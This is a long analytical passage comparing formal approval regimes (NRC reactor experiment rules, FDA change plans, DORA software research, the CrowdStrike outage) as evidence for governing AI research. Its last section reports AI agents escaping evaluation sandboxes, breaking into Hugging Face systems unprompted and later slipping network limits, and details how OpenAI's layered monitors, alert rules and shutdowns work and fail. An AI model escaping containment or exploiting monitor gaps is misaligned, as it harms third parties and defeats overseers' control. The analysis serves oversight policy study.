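Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) makes most such decisions unnecessary. It covers power stations as well as research reactors. Under the version in force in July 2026, published in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a licence holder may, without first asking the NRC, change the plant or procedures described in the safety report and run tests or experiments that the report does not describe.

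The licence holder must first ask whether the proposal would require a change to the technical specifications. If so, the NRC has to amend the licence before the work can start. If not, eight questions remain. Would the proposal:

1. make an accident that the safety report covers more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
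4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover?
6. create the possibility of a malfunction of safety equipment with a new result?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms?
8. depart from the methods of calculation in the safety report?

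If any answer is yes, the proposal goes to the NRC. If every answer is no, the licence holder can go ahead but must write down the reasons. It keeps records of experiments for five years and sends the NRC a summary of each one at least every 24 months.

The university therefore has to show only that the experiment adds almost nothing to dangers already analyzed, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe. Under questions 5 and 6, a new kind of hazard goes to the regulator even if it looks milder than the familiar ones. Question 8 prevents a university whose experiment failed one calculation from switching to a more forgiving one.

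People can still disagree about which side of the line a proposal falls on. The rule does not put a number on "minimal". In 2024 inspectors cited the University of Utah for making a change under 50.59 that they thought required new technical specifications, but the NRC later withdrew the citation, according to *Facility Inspection Reports*, a list kept by TRTR, an association of research reactors. Licence holders compare each proposal with the safety report as modified by earlier changes, so a long series of minimal increases could in principle add up. The details may soon change because the NRC is revising its regulations wholesale under an executive order of May 2025.

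### Routine, modified and special experiments

Each reactor's staff sort the experiments that do not need the regulator's approval. The University of Texas publishes the procedures of its Nuclear Engineering Teaching Laboratory (NETL). Anyone who wants to put material in the reactor pool, or expose it to direct radiation from the pool, submits a request to a senior reactor operator. The request describes the materials, equipment, likely times and how the reactor must run.

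A special experiment is approved for one use only. A supervising operator and a designated member of the university's reactor committee both sign for it and attach a written analysis. Afterwards they compare the results with their criteria and can reclassify the experiment as routine, so that it can be repeated. For a routine experiment, a senior operator checks that the conditions match the existing authorisation, notes any differences and signs. NETL's operating procedures also require the supervisor to confirm that a valid authorisation exists and then approve an operation request for each run.

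Some reactors have a middle tier, the modified routine experiment, for work that differs slightly from what the committee has approved but adds no new hazard. Texas has no tier of that name, but its staff may approve minor deviations from a routine experiment. If a deviation becomes routine, the committee has to amend the authorisation. This is sensible because exceptions easily become normal practice without anyone deciding they should.

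The Texas committee also approves new procedures and substantial revisions, after the laboratory's radiation safety specialist, reactor manager and director have reviewed them. The director can make minor changes without the committee. A senior operator can depart from a procedure in unusual circumstances but must log and report the departure. Unlike the naval shipyard workers who refuelled reactors, staff need not have a procedure open for a familiar or simple task. NETL accepts that procedures cannot cover every circumstance and expects staff to use good judgement.

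### An example from each tier

How staff treat an experiment depends partly on a limit on its reactivity effect. Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from holding steady. In a steady reactor, each generation of neutrons is the same size as the last. Adding 0.001 of reactivity makes each generation about 0.1 per cent larger than the last, so the power rises. The danger increases sharply at around 0.006 or 0.007, above which power can multiply in a fraction of a second. Below that level, the reaction depends on a small share of neutrons that emerge late, which gives operators and control systems time to respond.

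The NRC's 2004 inspection guide, *Class I Research and Test Reactor Experiments*, gives example thresholds, some of which apply to reactors with one common type of fuel. Each reactor's technical specifications set the binding limits.

| Effect on reactivity | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | Staff need not measure the effect |
| Below 0.002 | Staff can insert or remove the sample while the reactor runs, if radiation levels allow |
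| 0.002 to about 0.006 | The sample rests on a support instead of hanging from a string or wire |
| Above 0.006 | Staff fix the sample in place |

The guide's example of a routine experiment is irradiating gold foil. A thin foil barely affects reactivity, which the operator can confirm by checking that the control rod hardly moves. One qualified person can approve the experiment because the committee has already approved the type. Reed aims to respond to requests within three to five business days, though the response may not be an approval. Preparing, irradiating and measuring a sample can take from hours to weeks, so approval may not be the slowest step.

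As an example of the middle tier, suppose a geologist with standing approval to irradiate rocks wants to try some with more boron. Boron absorbs neutrons, so inserting the rocks slows the chain reaction and removing them speeds it up. If staff calculate an effect of 0.0015, the rocks could still go in and out while the reactor runs, but the effect would be large enough to measure. A senior operator might approve that as a minor deviation. At 0.004, the rocks would need a support, and the committee would have good reason to review the plan. Reed is stricter and requires special approval for more than trace amounts of boron, though its staff may rely on the effect of similar past samples.

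Experiments with uranium usually count as special experiments, because uranium can split in the reactor and produce radioactive gas. Reed requires special approval for more than 1 milligram of uranium or thorium in a container. In Slovenia, the Jožef Stefan Institute (2026) supervises every experiment with fissile material and sets a limit of 30 milligrams as a stand-in for dose, which experimenters may exceed if they prove that a failure would not expose staff to more than the legal annual dose. Under the NRC's guide, if an experiment has a significant potential hazard, the committee approves a written plan for running the reactor from the experiment's insertion to its removal, and a senior operator directly supervises the handling. The Texas procedures set no deadline for reviewing a special experiment.

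An American reactor committee cannot approve the use of explosives on its own. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, told reactor operators that it had to review the use of explosives, and the NRC still requires its own review for irradiating them. Reed bans explosives, while the Slovenian institute allows 25 milligrams and accepts special capsules if the experimenter shows they can withstand a detonation.

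### Breaches of the limits

Inspectors sometimes find experiments that break the rules. TRTR lists 14 operations inspections for the first half of 2026, three of which found violations. Two of those three involved experiments. Staff at Purdue University had followed a procedure that the reactor committee had not approved, and experiments at the University of Missouri had exceeded reactivity limits.

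This oversight takes little of the regulator's time. In its guide, the NRC suggests that inspectors examine half of the experiments that are new or changed since the last visit, and allows about six hours on site. Inspectors can also check a university's written reasons for not consulting the NRC. This partly addresses the incentive problem in premise B2 (that people can identify dangerous operations in advance), because a researcher who argues for too low a category leaves a written record of the argument.

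The Texas reactor had a more serious failure, which did not involve an experiment. *14-Day Report* (Charlton, Whaley and Terry, 2022) informed the NRC that two aluminium-clad fuel elements had gone into the core on 4 January 2022. The reactor ran with them until staff discovered the mistake on 17 October. The licence did not permit that cladding, and TRTR records that the safety committee had not reviewed changes to the facility. Exact limits did not help while staff were wrong about what was in the core. AI researchers can similarly be wrong about what a model can access during an evaluation.

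### Medical AI that changes after approval

Reactor experiments have stayed much the same for decades. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* reports that staff found nothing wrong with a November 1973 guide on setting limits for such experiments. AI models change much faster, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, has created a kind of envelope for them.

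The maker of an AI-enabled device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has approved the device and its plan, the maker can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some changes still require a new application.

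The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). An earlier final version from December 2024 replaced an April 2023 draft. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes that the FDA also drafted guidance in August 2024 applying the idea to devices without AI. These documents make recommendations but report no results. The time saved would depend on how many makers use plans and how many applications each plan replaces.

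Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on scans from new machines if it tests each version on 2,000 scans kept out of training. The company could release a new version only if it missed no more strokes and raised no more false alarms than the one on sale. If the new version failed, hospitals would keep the old one. The plan would not cover software that looks for tumours.

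The company and the FDA have agreed on a test and a pass mark, so nobody has to predict how the retrained model will work internally. This weakens premise A3, that formal procedures need a settled technology. But the test is convincing because the software has one job and doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developers cannot list every way it might do harm.

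### An envelope for AI experiments

An approved envelope works only if staff can measure the quantity it limits before the experiment starts and can check whether the experiment stayed within the limit. The quantity must also predict harm, and the limit must leave a margin before the point where harm begins. Reactivity meets these conditions well, but each of the obvious AI quantities meets only some of them.

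Computing power is the easiest quantity to measure in advance, since researchers have to reserve the chips. It gives reasonable warning of a large training run that might produce a more capable model. It gives much less warning of dangerous experiments on a finished model, which may need little computing power. A fixed limit on computing power also becomes looser over time, because better methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation.

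Capability is closer to the source of the danger, but it is harder to measure. Laboratories can test a model only once some version of it exists, and a model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right way to draw out the ability. Perplexity is easier to forecast, but Pachocki could not say which abilities a model would have at a given score.

Network access looks more promising because engineers can list which outside addresses a model can reach, block the rest and test the block before the experiment begins. A model that really has no outside connection cannot act on a real website during the test. The limit does not prevent harm after staff move the model elsewhere, so it is better suited to evaluations than to release decisions.

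Tool access covers what the model can do with its connections, such as running code, sending email or spending money. Some limits on access directly restrict harm, much as a 25-milligram limit on explosives restricts the size of an explosion. If a $50 spending cap works, the model cannot spend $5,000. Counting tools would be a mistake, however, because a model that can run code may be able to build others.

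These quantities are more useful in combination, since harm during an experiment usually requires both an ability and a way to use it. A laboratory might give standing approval to any experiment that adjusts a model already in wide internal use, takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train it, has no outside connection and cannot spend money. Software could check the computing, network and spending limits in seconds and let the researcher start. A reviewer would have to approve opening a network connection or running the first tests on a stronger model.

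This arrangement makes premise B2 easier to satisfy because the laboratory only has to identify a class of experiments it is confident are harmless and review the rest, rather than recognise every dangerous experiment in advance. However, harmless but unfamiliar experiments have to wait for review. A university reactor can accept this because much of its work is repetitive, but a frontier laboratory may do more work that is new. If nine experiments in ten fall within the approved class, formality will barely affect most researchers, but if only half do, Claim A regains much of its force.

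The most serious objection is that a new capability can appear even when an experiment stays within its approved limits. Training might teach a model to find security flaws even if the researchers keep to every limit on computing power, connections and tools. Under the fifth question in 50.59, any proposal that might create a new type of accident would go to the regulator, but somebody has to think of the possibility first. Reactor engineers can compare a proposal with the accidents covered in their safety report, but AI researchers have no similarly complete list.

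One response is to design the limits for the worst case, as the Slovenian institute does when it requires a capsule to withstand detonation. If the isolation is good enough, what the model has learned matters less. But a capable model, unlike a sample of gold, can search for weaknesses in its container. The isolation therefore has to improve as models do, because a margin that was ample for one model may be too small for the next.

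Standing approvals could also expire. In the NRC's example, staff must document a routine experiment again if the original group has not run it for a year. An AI laboratory could instead cancel its standing approvals whenever a new model scores above an agreed level, then restore them after repeating its tests. During long training runs, it could test the model at intervals and pause training if the model's abilities were growing faster than forecast. If a new model arrived internally every 30 days and the tests took three days, routine experiments on the newest model would be unavailable 10 per cent of the time, though researchers could continue with older models. More frequent testing would shorten the time a new ability could go unnoticed, but the tests might still miss it.

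## Commercial software: approvals, speed and failures

Commercial software companies change their products far more often than universities change their reactor experiments. Some release new versions many times a day, and a customer who dislikes the result can go to a competitor. Many of these companies have required formal approval for changes, so researchers can compare them with companies that haven't.

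### How DORA measures speed and stability

Most of the evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program that grew out of industry surveys in 2013 and has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim presented the early results in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) added almost 1,000 survey responses, bringing the total to more than 31,000 over six years.

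Respondents, mostly engineers and managers, described the main application they worked on. DORA measured speed by how often a team deploys (puts a new version into use) and how long a finished change takes to reach users. It measured stability by the share of changes that cause a failure someone has to fix and how long service takes to recover. It then grouped teams with similar answers, and the table shows the groups at the two extremes.

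| Measure | Elite teams (20% of respondents) | Low performers (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | Several a day | One every one to six months |
| Time from finished change to use | Under a day | One to six months |
| Share of changes that fail | 0–15% | 46–60% |
| Time to restore service | Under an hour | One week to one month |

Changes made by elite teams, the fastest group, were about a seventh as likely to fail as those made by low performers. This suggests that the elite teams did not gain speed by giving up stability.

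### Approval from outside the team

*Accelerate* compares four ways of controlling changes: approval of every change by an outside body, such as a manager or change advisory board; approval of high-risk changes only; peer review; and no approval process. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of online study notes on the book, teams with peer review or no approval process performed best. Outside approval of every change was correlated with slower delivery, fewer deployments and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. In a passage reproduced by Vinta Software, the book concludes that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

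In the 2019 survey, respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Low performers were a small group, so most teams with formal approval were not among them. If half the respondents worked under such a process, about 17 per cent of that half would be low performers, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failures. The report does describe earlier research as finding approvals "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would normally mean fewer failures, but this is probably a slip, since it contradicts both the book and the rest of the page.

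DORA's explanation, which the survey data supported, is that approvals lead teams to release changes in larger batches. Suppose a team finishes two changes every working day and a board meets every second Thursday. Twenty changes then go out together, and if the service breaks, engineers have twenty possible causes to check instead of one. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were also 1.8 times more likely to belong to an elite team, so some of the delay may come from confusion about the process rather than from the approval requirement itself.

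*Accelerate* found no significant correlation between performance and approval limited to high-risk changes. This result bears most directly on Claim B, that formality need cover only a few operations. The 2019 result is less encouraging, because DORA asked about approval of "significant changes", which sounds like a limited rule, and still found worse performance. The two results are compatible if organisations call many changes significant. An AI laboratory that required approval only for high-consequence operations would also have to define them narrowly to save much time.

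Some evidence does not depend on surveys. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes. Change advisory boards had approved more than 90 per cent of the major ones, and some firms had rejected none during 2019. A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, because engineers may prepare more carefully when they expect questions. But if a board never rejects a change, that extra care is the only benefit that can justify its delays.

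### What fast teams use instead

Fast teams still control their changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* notes that regulators often require someone other than the author to approve each change. A colleague on the same team can do this by reviewing the code before it joins the main version, and the system that stores the code can record who wrote each change and who approved it. These teams keep prior approval and written records, both of which Rickover would recognise. They give up an independent reviewer for one who understands the work and can often answer the same day.

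Automated tests run whenever someone changes the code, and they can enforce an approved envelope of limits as well as catch mistakes. DORA gives the example of a check that blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

Tests and reviewers miss faults, so many teams release software in stages. They send a new version to a small group of machines or users first. This stage is often called a canary release. If errors stay at their normal level, the team extends the release to larger groups. If errors rise, it rolls back to the old version. Suppose a service has a million users and the team starts with 1 per cent of them. If it notices a serious fault and rolls back before going further, at most 10,000 people encounter the fault.

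Like the FDA's change plans, quick rollback weakens premise A3, the need for a settled technology, because a team only has to decide in advance which measurements would trigger a return to the old version. But the old version must be available, and restoring it must stop the damage. Many teams do not thoroughly check even that the old version is available. Only 40 per cent of the 2019 respondents tested disaster recovery on their live systems at least once a year.

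### Objections to the survey evidence

DORA recruited respondents through email lists and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that its sample probably leaves out organisations unfamiliar with DevOps, a movement that favours frequent, automated releases. Respondents from that movement may already dislike approval boards, and they estimated their own teams' failure rates.

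The survey also captures each team at a single moment, so it cannot show what came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If 30 per cent of a bank's changes failed and a new approval board cut that to 15 per cent, a survey would then show the bank failing as often as a company that had always had a 15 per cent rate without a board. The data would show no link between approval and failures, even though the board had halved the bank's failure rate. Organisation size may also distort the comparison, since companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and DORA thinks heavy procedures and tightly connected software are both partly responsible.

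A more serious problem for AI is that DORA's measures suit repairable failures. Suppose an elite team deploys four times a day and 5 per cent of its changes fail. In a 250-day working year it has 50 failures, each lasting less than an hour. A low performer that deploys six times a year, with half its changes failing, has three failures, each lasting at least a week. Most customers would prefer the elite team. But if every failure did permanent harm, recovery times would not matter, and the elite team would have done far more damage. DORA's finding that approvals do not reduce the failure *rate* is therefore weak evidence on whether a laboratory should require approval for operations whose failures it cannot undo.

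### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide computer outage with an update that it considered routine. Its Falcon sensor monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company tested each new version of the sensor's code, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the patterns the sensor looks for went through automated checks but were not released in stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived. CrowdStrike classed these patterns as configuration data, not code, and wanted to distribute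 them quickly because attackers keep changing their methods.

The fault dated from February, when a new sensor version introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four updates had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern that used the last field. The automated checker passed it because its programmers had assumed the sensor would supply 21 values. When sensors tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

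CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed an estimated 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the crashed machines needed manual repair. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99 per cent of its earlier level by 29 July, ten days after the update.

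An approval board would probably have let the update through. CrowdStrike said it had relied on its March tests, the automated checker and the earlier updates, all of which had worked. This reasoning has the same weakness as Byrnes's example of testing ever larger bombs, because four successes were no evidence about a field that none of them had used. Staged release would have helped much more. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a thousand of the machines that later crashed, about 8,500 would have crashed and the company would probably have seen the problem within minutes.

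The outage therefore supports DORA's advice on staged release and shows that speed and automated checks alone are not enough. It also casts doubt on premise B2, that people can identify dangerous operations in advance. CrowdStrike had a graded approach, but it graded updates by file type rather than by the harm a bad update could do. Both types went to software running in the kernel of the same computers, so either could crash them.

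CrowdStrike added a check on the number of fields when engineers build the sensor, and another that stops the sensor from reading a value that does not exist. It also began testing every new pattern, where previously it had run its main stress test only once for each type. New patterns now go to a canary group and then to increasingly large groups, and engineers wait at each stage to study the results. Customers can choose when and where to install them. Two outside security firms began reviewing the code, and the company commissioned an independent review of its process from development to release. None of these changes required a board to approve each update, but the waits leave customers in the later groups exposed to new attacks for longer.

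### AI-written code and human reviewers

Software teams now have far more code to check. DORA's 2024 survey estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 per cent fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2 per cent rise in instability. For *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people, 90 per cent of whom used AI at work. It found that greater use of AI was now associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability, which DORA measures by failed deployments and unplanned repairs. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams under pressure to move faster tend to improve speed before stability.

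DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses the term "verification tax" for the time developers spend checking AI-generated code. It warns that testing and change approval have to grow with the volume of code. Spotify appears to have reached a similar conclusion. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company responded to the increase by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

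The most detailed evidence on reviewers comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to the main code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year using AI, and measured output by merged pull requests.

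The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, though He and colleagues cautiously attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much work on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
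|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without human review. Half of all pull requests, both before and after, got a human approval with no comment. Those approvals would satisfy a rule requiring a second signature, but they don't show whether the reviewer understood the change.

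Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These results are somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code. The company also did not randomize its developers' AI use or its timing, and it was unusually well placed to benefit, with no limit on AI tool spending.

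Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50 per cent and the number of releases by only 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

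Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains after AI has written the code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values one could easily replace the other. Suppose one stage of production gives equal weight to AI output *A* and human effort *H*, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for the stage's output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21 per cent, and no increase in *A*, however large, can raise it by more than 26 per cent.

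Human review may limit how often teams release software, but the GitHub data do not isolate its effect. A team that writes three times as much code may not want to release more often, because users dislike constant updates. Managers can also remove the limit by letting more code through without human review, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. If an AI laboratory required a person to approve every experiment, then as AI wrote more of them, the laboratory could either accept growing delays, which would strengthen premise A2, or let people approve experiments without properly checking them.

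The alternative is to decide in advance which work needs human judgement, as He and colleagues recommend for code. The best practical argument for Claim B in the software evidence is that reviewers who don't have to approve routine changes have time to read the dangerous ones. Automated review can cover much of the routine work, though a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, especially if the same company trained both.

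### Undoing a mistake in an AI laboratory

Peer review, small batches and automated tests should work for the code that runs AI experiments, since it is ordinary software in most respects. Researchers can often run a small version of an experiment first, which is a kind of staged release. Beyond that, how well the comparison with commercial software holds depends on which actions the laboratory can undo.

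| AI work | Can the laboratory undo a failure? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Changing code for an isolated experiment | Usually, by restoring the old version | Peer review, tests and rollback |
| Training a model on isolated computers | Mostly, by returning to a saved copy, but it loses the computing time | Short trial runs and tests at intervals |
| Offering a model on the company's own servers | Partly; it can withdraw the model but not what users have already done with it | Staged release and monitoring, after prior review for severe risks |
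| Letting a model act on outside systems | Often not | Approval before opening the connection |
| Publishing a model's files for download | No | Full review beforehand |

Rollback works in the second row only while the isolation holds. If a model in training sends out confidential data or breaks into another computer, restoring yesterday's copy does not undo that harm. This is another reason to require approval for network connections.

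Staged release also works only if faults appear while the first group is still small. CrowdStrike's fault would have, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. A model's faults may be much rarer. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. At 100 million conversations, the company should expect about a hundred cases, and withdrawing the model would not undo the help already given.

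## OpenAI's training pauses and new operating rules in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier research several times and added new operating rules. Because it was competing with Anthropic and Google throughout, its experience comes closer than any earlier case to a direct test of Claim A, that formality would cripple AI research.

The first interruption was small and affected a model in limited use inside OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the model, which was trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI withdrew access. The company built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

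An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the decision boded well for safety, because the company had taken down a popular system even though this somewhat slowed its own progress. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz was glad of the decision but not glad that it counted as good news. Mowshowitz argued that developers can learn from failures if they look for the underlying problem, but that those who keep patching the latest symptom are "sitting on a time bomb".

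### The Hugging Face incident

A much worse failure was already under way in July, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off some safeguards so the tests would show what the models could do, and relied on isolated computing environments to contain them. The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

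From 8 July, AI agents running on these models got around the isolation and reached the public internet, where they looked for material to help them solve the test problems. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had instructed them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the escape began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. It informed Hugging Face and started containing the problem on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident did not affect customer data or products.

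Staff had seen warnings before the escape. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the internet when it should not have had access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff took the service offline, repaired it and let the hacking evaluations resume on 7 July, the day before the escape began.

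The naval shipyard workers who refuelled reactors had to stop whenever anyone had a doubt, sometimes for days. If OpenAI's staff had followed that rule in June, they would have paused the evaluation until somebody understood what the agents were doing. A delay of a few days would have been minor compared with the disruption that followed, although stopping at every alert would waste a lot of time if most alerts are harmless. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

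The incident is also evidence against premise B2, that people can identify the dangerous operations in advance. OpenAI had mainly monitored frontier models in internal use and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work, but not all other runs that used tools. The break-in came from an evaluation designed to measure a dangerous ability. According to the technical report, the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Like CrowdStrike before its outage, OpenAI had a suitable check but applied it to a different category of work.

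Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The company had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. Astra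 had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the threshold. It acted because Astra might have reached the threshold, without waiting for proof, and announced the finding a day after reaching it. This was the closest OpenAI came that summer to working like a reactor committee, which agrees beforehand on a limit and a consequence for reaching it.

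The broader slowdown became public on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while engineers strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. In this kind of training, developers score the results of a model's actions and adjust the model towards higher scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, with no restart date. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence on whether the large run would be safe.

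OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. On 18 August, engineers still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads into more secure environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which avoided one of the mistakes at Los Alamos, where the stand-down delayed repairs to known hazards.

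Much of this burden came from rebuilding research systems while people waited to use them, so it is weak evidence of how burdensome the same rules would be once the systems exist. An experiment designed from the start to run without the internet may take no longer than one with a connection, but converting hundreds of old experiments takes engineers' time, and the researchers who depend on them have to wait.

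OpenAI slowed down without an agreement that its main rival, Anthropic, would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each needed to attract investors as well as keep customers.

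### Automated monitoring

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They refer suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

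OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This August rule reverses the default from June, when the staff on call let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

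Checking in stages reduces both the number of cases people must read and the cost of automated review. Suppose a laboratory's models carry out a million tasks a week and the first detectors flag 1 per cent of them. That leaves 10,000 records a week, too many for people to read carefully. If the automated investigators dismiss all but one in a thousand of those, ten cases reach a human. The investigators cost more to run than the detectors, but they examine only one task in a hundred.

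OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent more computing power applies only to the inference being monitored, and the figure varied substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, including during reinforcement learning. If monitored inference took up 40 per cent of a laboratory's research computing, monitoring would add about 8 per cent to the total.

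This burden differs from the delays in premise A2 because the researcher starts an experiment at the usual time and waits only if an alarm goes off. A company can also buy computing power more easily than it can shorten a committee's deliberations.

The monitoring rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it covers any inference with tools. Because the threshold is fixed, the rule will cover more work over time. In August only the newest models were as capable as Sol, but in a year or two most models that OpenAI's researchers use may be. Premise B3, that dangerous operations are a small share of the work, would then no longer hold for this rule. A company could probably accept such broad coverage for a check that uses computing power, but a rule requiring three executives to sign would be much harder to extend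 to every experiment.

False alarms could still slow the research, as they did during the first start-up of the Mark I submarine reactor. OpenAI wants its monitors to catch nearly all cases of known kinds of misbehaviour, and detectors tuned this way usually raise more false alarms. If one false alarm a week paused a training run for four hours, the run would lose about 2.4 per cent of its time. With ten a week, it would lose almost a quarter, and the team would have a strong motive to make the monitor less sensitive.

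### The September stop

By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the stronger safeguards the model would need. The company announced the finished model within days.

On 20 September, another internal research model gained limited internet access during training. It was working on a search task and should have seen only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help with a research question. This was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had spent two months trying to make such an escape impossible.

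TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have stopped the run, but it failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

Detection time had fallen from eleven days in July to 15 minutes, but stopping a run had not improved as much. The August rule required staff to pause a run within 30 minutes of an alert unless they could show that the alarm was false, and this run continued for about two hours past that deadline. Evidently, staff could acknowledge an alert without anyone checking whether the run had stopped.

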